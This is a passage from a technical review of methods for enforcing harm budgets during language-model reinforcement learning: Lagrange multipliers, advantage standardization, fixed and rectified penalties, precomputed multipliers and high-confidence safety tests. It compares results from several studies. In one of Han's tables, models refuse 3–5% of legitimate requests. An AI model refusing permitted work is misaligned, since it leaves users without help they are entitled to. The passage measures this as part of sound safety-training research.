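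Girgis and colleagues compared combined rewards with separate standardization in all three of their settings. Their multipliers and the reward's weight add up to 1, so a multiplier near 1 leaves almost no weight for the reward or the other multipliers.

In the grid game, combined rewards drove both violation rates almost to zero early in training, although the learned multipliers stayed small. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and much noisier, and at one point the weights on the goal and on lava swapped order. Keeping violations near zero reduced the agent's ability to reach the goal. With separate standardization, the agent used its 1% allowance, and training was more stable across the five seeds.

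A test with fixed weights clarifies the cause. With combined rewards, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost entirely, whereas with separate standardization, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose. The combined-reward result fits the formula because, when all eight attempts in a group reach the goal, only the penalties vary, and the division restores them to full strength.

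In the driving experiment with combined rewards, by contrast, the multiplier for staying in the drivable area rose close to its maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below the 99% target throughout training. Progress along the route kept improving for much of the run, even though the weight on progress was close to zero. Scenes in which every sampled path stayed on the road would produce this result, but Girgis and colleagues don't report how common such scenes were.

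With separate standardization, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as the weight on progress decreased. On real test scenes, the finished model left the drivable area 7.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the model trained with combined rewards. Collision rates were nearly equal. The overall benchmark score was 0.774 with separate standardization and 0.743 without it, and the gap was wider on artificial scenes (0.516 versus 0.436).

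The third setting is the mathematics task, which rewards short answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The two formatting constraints had targets of 99%. The correctness target rose with model size, so that small models were not given a target they could not meet. The table shows correctness on test problems, with average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Model size | Correctness target | Combined rewards | *GDPO*, no target | Separate standardization |
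|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% (247) | 62.9% (297) | 71.2% (293) |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% (335) | 77.0% (330) | 80.2% (350) |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% (120) | 76.8% (127) | 88.7% (257) |

Separate standardization gave the most correct answers of the three at every model size. With combined rewards, the largest model's answers were less than half as long, and it solved fewer problems than the 3-billion-parameter model. The reward for brevity would have this effect if it kept its full strength in groups where every answer was correct.

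However, Girgis and colleagues write that training met all the thresholds on the training problems. If that includes the 7-billion-parameter model with combined rewards, its correctness dropped from at least 95% in training to 73.1% on the test, and a multiplier that failed to reach the update wouldn't explain the drop. They also report no repeated runs for this experiment. A PPO version with multipliers did about as well at the largest size (89.1%) but worse at the two smaller ones.

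### Four kinds of advantage under a safety budget

Han tested the cancellation directly on harmful text. With calibrated scores, a harm budget of 0.10 and standard group scaling, λ rose to 3.2–4.7 in three seeds, while the estimated harm rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.21. Harm on test prompts averaged 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a budget. The budget did not lower harm in any seed.

Han also trained models with four kinds of advantage, using one seed. The last column is the KL divergence from the starting model in the calibrated run.

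| Advantage | Harm, no budget | Harm, raw scores | Harm, calibrated scores | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, divided by group spread | 8.0% | – | 10.6% | 0.037 |
| Combined, divided by batch spread | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 0.032 |
| Unscaled | 13.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% | 0.024 |
| Each term standardized separately | 8.0% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 0.048 |

The rows start from different levels of harm, so the fairest comparison is within each row. Without a budget, the unscaled model was more harmful, probably because it learned less from its smaller advantages in 80 steps. The calibrated budget lowered harm by 6.2 points with unscaled advantages and by 3.0 points with separate standardization. Over three seeds, separate standardization ended with less harm than unscaled advantages (4.8% versus 6.1%) but moved the model about twice as far from its starting point.

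Dividing by the spread of the whole batch left differences that Han couldn't distinguish from chance. The multiplier doesn't cancel, but its main effect is to weaken training on legitimate prompts. Suppose half the responses in a batch answer harmful prompts, half answer legitimate ones, and at λ = 0 every reward is 0.2 above or below its group average. Every advantage is then +1 or −1. At λ = 4, the harmful-prompt differences grow to 1.0, the batch spread grows to 0.72, and the advantages become ±1.39 on harmful prompts and ±0.28 on legitimate ones. Multiplying the harmful-prompt differences by five therefore increases the training signal on harmful prompts by 39% and reduces it on legitimate ones by 72%.

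Even a multiplier that reaches the update takes time to change. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses separate standardization to train a robot arm to avoid obstacles, with a cost budget of 0.2 and α = 0.05. In one simulated task, the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates. If cost stayed 0.1 over budget, 20 updates would raise the multiplier by 0.1, so the starting value largely determined the penalty.

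### What to check when λ rises and cost doesn't move

The quickest check needs no training. It involves computing the advantages for a saved batch of scored responses with the current λ, then again with double that value, and comparing the results separately for harmful and legitimate prompts. If the advantages on harmful prompts barely change, the multiplier isn't reaching the update. If they do change, the problem has another cause.

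| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Group scaling cancels λ, or the code never applies it | Double λ on a saved batch | Advantages on harmful prompts stay the same |
| Batch scaling redirects λ | Same check | Advantages shrink on legitimate prompts and barely grow on harmful ones |
| Division by 1 + λ has flattened the effect | Plot λ/(1 + λ) | The share is above about 0.9 and nearly flat |
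| Responses to the same prompt all have similar costs | Measure the spread of cost in each group | The spread is near zero in most groups |
| λ is still too small | Compare λ times the cost spread with the reward spread | The cost term is much smaller |
| The KL penalty holds the model back | Start a short run from the same checkpoint with a lower β | Cost starts to fall |
| Another constraint takes most of the weight | Remove that constraint for a short run | Cost starts to fall |
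| The budget is infeasible | Train on cost alone, with unscaled advantages | Cost levels off above the budget |
| The scorer overstates harm | Label a sample of responses | The labeled rate is already within the budget |

Costs within a group are often similar. Given four attempts at each of Han's 598 candidate prompts, the starting model produced both harmful and harmless responses for only 130.

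Constraints are especially likely to compete when the multipliers must sum to 1. Girgis and colleagues warn that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on the others. The infeasible constraint's multiplier keeps growing, which leaves less weight for constraints the model could meet.

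## Can the budget or the multiplier be set without trial and error?

A developer who trains with a budget has to choose the budget τ, a starting value for the multiplier λ, a step size and usually a cap, and often learns from failed runs which choice was wrong. Researchers have proposed four shortcuts: fixing the penalty weight, penalizing only the cost above the budget, calculating the multiplier before training, and adding a statistical safety margin. Each removes at least one choice, but the developer still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

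### A fixed penalty weight

The simplest shortcut is to train on r − λc with a constant λ, which removes both the budget and the multiplier update. With a KL penalty, each λ has a single best policy. In principle, training with the λ that a budget requires should therefore produce the same model as training with the budget, but that λ is hard to find.

Dai and colleagues tried fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's responses with the starting model's, and plotted how often the trained model won on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did.

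If the theory held exactly, an adjustable multiplier couldn't beat every fixed weight, so something else must explain the gap. The best weight may lie between the values the team tried. The changing multiplier may have led training along a better path, as Spoor and colleagues suggested for robots. The updates may also have differed in scale, because only the adjustable version's formula divides by 1 + λ. The gap could also be due to chance, since the team reports no repeated runs. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a fixed λ of 3 did better on both qualities than their adjustable multiplier. Dai and colleagues' comparison shows that a fixed weight is easy to get wrong, but it is weak evidence that adjusting the weight produces a better model.

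Han trained new models with the harm multiplier λ fixed at 2.0 or 1.42, its peak and final values in an earlier run that had worked. That run used Jev as the scorer and a harm budget of 0.10.

| Training | Harm | Refusals of legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 12.2% | 4% |
| Budget of 0.10 | 7.6% | 3% |
| λ fixed at 2 | 8.1% | 5% |
| λ fixed at 1.42 | 12.0% | 4% |

Results with the fixed weight of 2 differed from those of the budgeted run by no more than chance, while the weight of 1.42 had no detectable effect. Han concludes that the only way to find a weight that works is to see how the multiplier changes during a budgeted run. If so, a fixed weight is a poor shortcut, because choosing it requires doing a budgeted run first.

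Much of the 3.9-point gap between the two fixed weights could be chance, because each was run only once, and runs with the same budget but different random seeds varied by 4.7 points. With Han's settings, the update on harmful prompts is proportional to 1 + λ, so raising λ from 1.42 to 2 strengthens it by only 24%.

A weight that suits one scorer may not suit another. Han reused λ = 2 with the open Qwen scorer and got 9.7% harm, compared with 7.1% for a calibrated budget. The fixed weight still beat a badly calibrated budget, which used the scorer's raw scores and gave 12.7%. Han's fixed-weight run had no extra penalty on refusals, so the scorer's inflated refusal rate couldn't increase such a penalty. More generally, training with a fixed weight doesn't involve comparing the average score with a target, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect it.

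The drawback is that the developer learns the resulting level of harm only after training. The penalty also stays on even when it is no longer needed, whereas under Han's loosest budget the penalty switched off.

### A penalty that starts at the budget

Pandit and colleagues keep the budget but replace the multiplier with a large constant weight on the excess cost:

maximize E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − τ, 0)

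One method combines a rectified penalty with the usual KL penalty. The rectified penalty is zero when the cost is below the budget, so the model gains nothing by lowering its cost further. Liu and colleagues clipped the cost of long answers in a similar way, but for each answer separately.

The two-response example shows the advantage over a fixed weight. With a budget of 0 and no KL penalty, the best policy gives full help half the time, and the required multiplier is 0.5.

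| λ | Share of full help, ordinary fixed weight | Share of full help, rectified penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 50% |

The rectified penalty gives the right answer for every weight above 0.5. More generally, when the search covers all response distributions, it gives the right answer for any weight λ larger than λ*, the multiplier that the budget requires. Each unit of cost over the budget can raise the rest of the objective by at most λ*, while the penalty subtracts λ, so going over budget lowers the total. If λ is smaller than λ*, the model goes over budget just as it would with an ordinary fixed weight.

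The developer therefore needs only a large enough weight. The minimum depends on the budget, because λ* rises steeply near the lowest feasible cost. In Chittepu and colleagues' budget sweep, a weight of 10 would be enough for a budget of −4.25 but not for −4.50.

Pandit and colleagues assume that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max and that training finds the true optimum of the penalized objective, without the KL penalty. Under these assumptions, they prove that if λ ≥ R_max/ε, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget, and its expected cost is at most τ + ε. The theorem doesn't involve λ*.

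The claim about reward is correct, because the best policy within the budget incurs no penalty. The claim about cost needs a correction. In its proof, a policy more than ε over budget has a net score below R_max − λε, which is at most zero, while the best policy within the budget scores at least zero. That lower bound on the best policy's score fails when rewards can be negative, as learned reward scores usually can be.

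For example, take R_max = 1, τ = 0 and ε = 0.1, so that λ = 10. A harmful response with reward 1 and cost 0.15 has a net score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A safe response with reward −1 and cost 0 has a net score of −1. The optimal policy therefore always gives the harmful response and exceeds the budget by 0.15, more than the 0.1 the theorem allows. Doubling the weight to 2R_max/ε fixes the proof.

Pandit and colleagues chose λ by comparing several values and call the right choice task-dependent, which contradicts their presentation of the method as free of hyperparameter tuning. In one comparison, a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 left many responses to jailbreak prompts unsafe. A fixed weight of 30 brought every response into the safe range but made many of them much less helpful. They list a weight of 20 for the final model.

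In theory, a weight of 30 should be no worse than 20 once both exceed λ*. Where 30 does worse in practice, part of the reason may be how training applies the penalty. If a batch's average cost is over budget, the cost part of the update gets the full weight λ, and otherwise it gets none. A batch that is 0.01 over budget therefore gets the same weight as one that is 2 points over.

Batch averages are noisy, so the penalty switches on and off even when the true expected cost is constant. Its average strength is λ times the share of batches over budget, and training settles when that strength is about λ*. If λ* is 1 and λ is 20, about 5% of batches must be over budget, which puts the true cost 1.6 standard errors below the budget. If λ is 2, half the batches must be over budget, and the true cost equals the budget. A large weight with small batches therefore enforces a stricter limit than the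 developer chose, through rare, very strong updates.

The experiments may not have tested this switching. The settings list budgets of −0.4 and −0.5, but scores from the new cost model lie between 0 and 1. If those budgets are correct, every batch is over budget and the method becomes a fixed weight of 20. If the minus signs are a mistake, the penalty switches off whenever the average score is below 0.4 or 0.5, which is a loose limit for a score meant as a probability of harm.

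Pandit and colleagues trained four models, one for each combination of two cost models and two ways of enforcing the budget. Human evaluators then labeled one response to each prompt.

| Cost model | Enforcement | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
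| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Label-trained | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Label-trained | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The rectified penalty improved every measure with both cost models, and the gains were largest with the label-trained one. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the four models in the same order on JailbreakBench. A heavier penalty could explain these large gains as well as rectification could. Training with an ordinary fixed weight of 20 would have distinguished the two explanations.

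The full method's lead over Safe RLHF was smaller in direct comparisons. Human evaluators compared responses to 1,172 prompts and preferred the full method's 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half.

The rectified penalty gives a stronger guarantee when a system chooses among finished responses, because it can apply to each one separately:

r − λ · max(c − τ, 0)

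If at least one candidate is within the budget and the multiplier λ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the budget by at most ε. This limit applies to each prompt separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another. Pandit and colleagues generated ten candidates for each of 80 prompts. A human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe and 73 both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 for Safe RLHF. The two systems also used different language models, so the selection rule explains only part of the difference.

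### Calculating the multiplier before training

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), a method from Chittepu and colleagues, calculates the multiplier λ from the starting model's responses. The best policy for any λ is a reweighted version of the starting model, so a developer can estimate that policy's cost without training it.

1. Sample 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and score them for reward and cost.
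2. Pick a trial λ and weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β), rescaling so that the weights for each prompt sum to one.
3. Average the costs with these weights to estimate the expected cost at that λ.
4. Try a higher λ if the estimate is over budget, and a lower one if it is under.

Raising λ never raises the expected cost, so each trial can halve the remaining range. In the two-response example with β = 1, a budget of −1 and a search range from 0 to 2, the first trial, λ = 1, gives a cost of −1.52, which is lower than necessary. The next trials are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, with costs of 0, −0.92 and −1.27, and the search closes in on 0.77. Ten trials narrow the range to about 0.002. The team's 10,000 resampled searches took about two minutes.

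The calculated multipliers were 0.6 for the Llama model and 2.0 for the Qwen model, so a value from one setup would have been a poor guess for the other.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove a finite-sample bound on the error in λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most E/μ, where μ is the smallest curvature of the dual function over the search range. E combines the error from using N prompts with the error from using K responses to each, and the second error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K. With 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the largest term that depends on N is about 0.21 times the largest possible cost score.

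The guarantee doesn't cover the experiment, because it requires E to be less than μ times the distance from the correct λ to the nearer end of the search range. Even with the most favorable values of the other constants, this requires more than 530 responses per prompt, and the experiment used 20. The required number also grows exponentially as the range of scores widens relative to β. The measurements are better evidence that the method works. The cost met every feasible budget in the sweep, and it also met the budget in a separate check on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

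The estimate is less reliable for training a model's weights than for choosing among sampled responses. If the starting model gives a certain response 1% of the time, 20 samples include it only 18% of the time, so the calculation would usually miss it even though training could make it common. When the system chooses among sampled responses, Chittepu and colleagues warn that the multiplier will be too aggressive if there are fewer responses than the calibration used.

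The calculation also requires prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use. In the earlier example, where the average cost is +2 on dangerous prompts and −8 on ordinary ones, increasing the share of dangerous prompts from 50% to 70% raises the overall average from −3 to −1.

Chittepu and colleagues describe their remedy, the 97.5th percentile of the resampled multipliers, as a heuristic without a theoretical guarantee. Resampling 2,000 prompts would typically change the share of dangerous ones by only about one percentage point. In this example, the 97.5th percentile would therefore allow for a rise in cost of about 0.2, far less than the actual rise of 2. The calibration and test prompts both came from the same dataset, BeaverTails, so the experiment doesn't show how well the multiplier works for different users.

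Huang and colleagues' one-shot method, which trains the model's weights with a precomputed multiplier λ, came close to its predicted safety gains, but Du and colleagues note that the theory behind it assumes the best policy under the learned cost model is feasible, which is hard to verify. They also note that SACPO's theoretical guarantee can become arbitrarily weak if λ, which the method takes as an input, is set far from the correct value. Calculating λ first could supply that input.

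Fixing λ in advance prevents it from oscillating, but also removes the feedback that would raise the penalty if the cost stayed above the predicted level.

### A statistical safety margin

A model can appear to meet its budget because the test happened to include easy prompts or lucky responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Guarantees* (2025) addresses this problem. Chittepu and colleagues describe this earlier method from their group as replacing the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. It uses the Seldonian framework, a general design for learning algorithms that limit the chance of returning a model that breaks a stated rule to a level δ chosen by the developer.

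Seldonian algorithms typically work in two stages. They first train a candidate model on one part of the data, aiming for a stricter limit than the real one so that the candidate is likely to pass. They then test it on data that they didn't use in training, and return no model if it fails. A common form of the test is

ĉ + z · s/√n ≤ τ

where ĉ is the average cost of n test responses, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. The left side is an upper confidence bound on the expected cost. With a budget of −3 and a standard deviation of 4, the test requires these averages:

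| Test responses | Safety margin | Highest average that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.58 | −3.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | −3.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | −3.07 |

This bound is approximate because it treats the average as following a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality gives an exact bound but needs known limits on the scores and a larger margin. With 1,000 responses scored between −10 and 10, the margin grows from 0.21 to 0.77.

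The test controls only sampling error, because the average of many scores approaches the cost model's expected score even if that score is wrong. More data can therefore make a harmful model more likely to pass. Suppose a language model's true harm rate is 14%, but a scorer that labels each response harmful or harmless marks only 9% as harmful on average. With a budget of 10% and δ = 5%, the language model passes about 19% of the time with 200 test responses and about 96% of the time with 10,000.

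A developer could address this by running the test on human labels instead of cost scores. With 500 labeled responses, a 10% budget and δ = 5%, a model would pass with at most 38 harmful responses, or 7.6%. The guarantee would depend on how accurate the annotators are and how closely the test prompts resemble real use.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. If a developer tests ten models that are each just over budget, using fresh data and δ = 5% each time, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer would have to count all the attempts when choosing δ.

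### What each method leaves to the developer

| Method | Choices it removes | Choices that remain or take their place |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight | Budget, starting λ, step size, cap | The weight itself, which determines a level of harm that the developer sees only after training |
| Rectified penalty | Starting λ, step size, cap | The budget, a weight above the required multiplier, and the batch size |
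| Precomputed multiplier | Final λ, step size | The budget, β, the search range, and calibration prompts that resemble real use |
| High-confidence test | How far below the budget the measured cost should be | The budget, δ, the test data, a stricter limit for training, and a way to enforce it |
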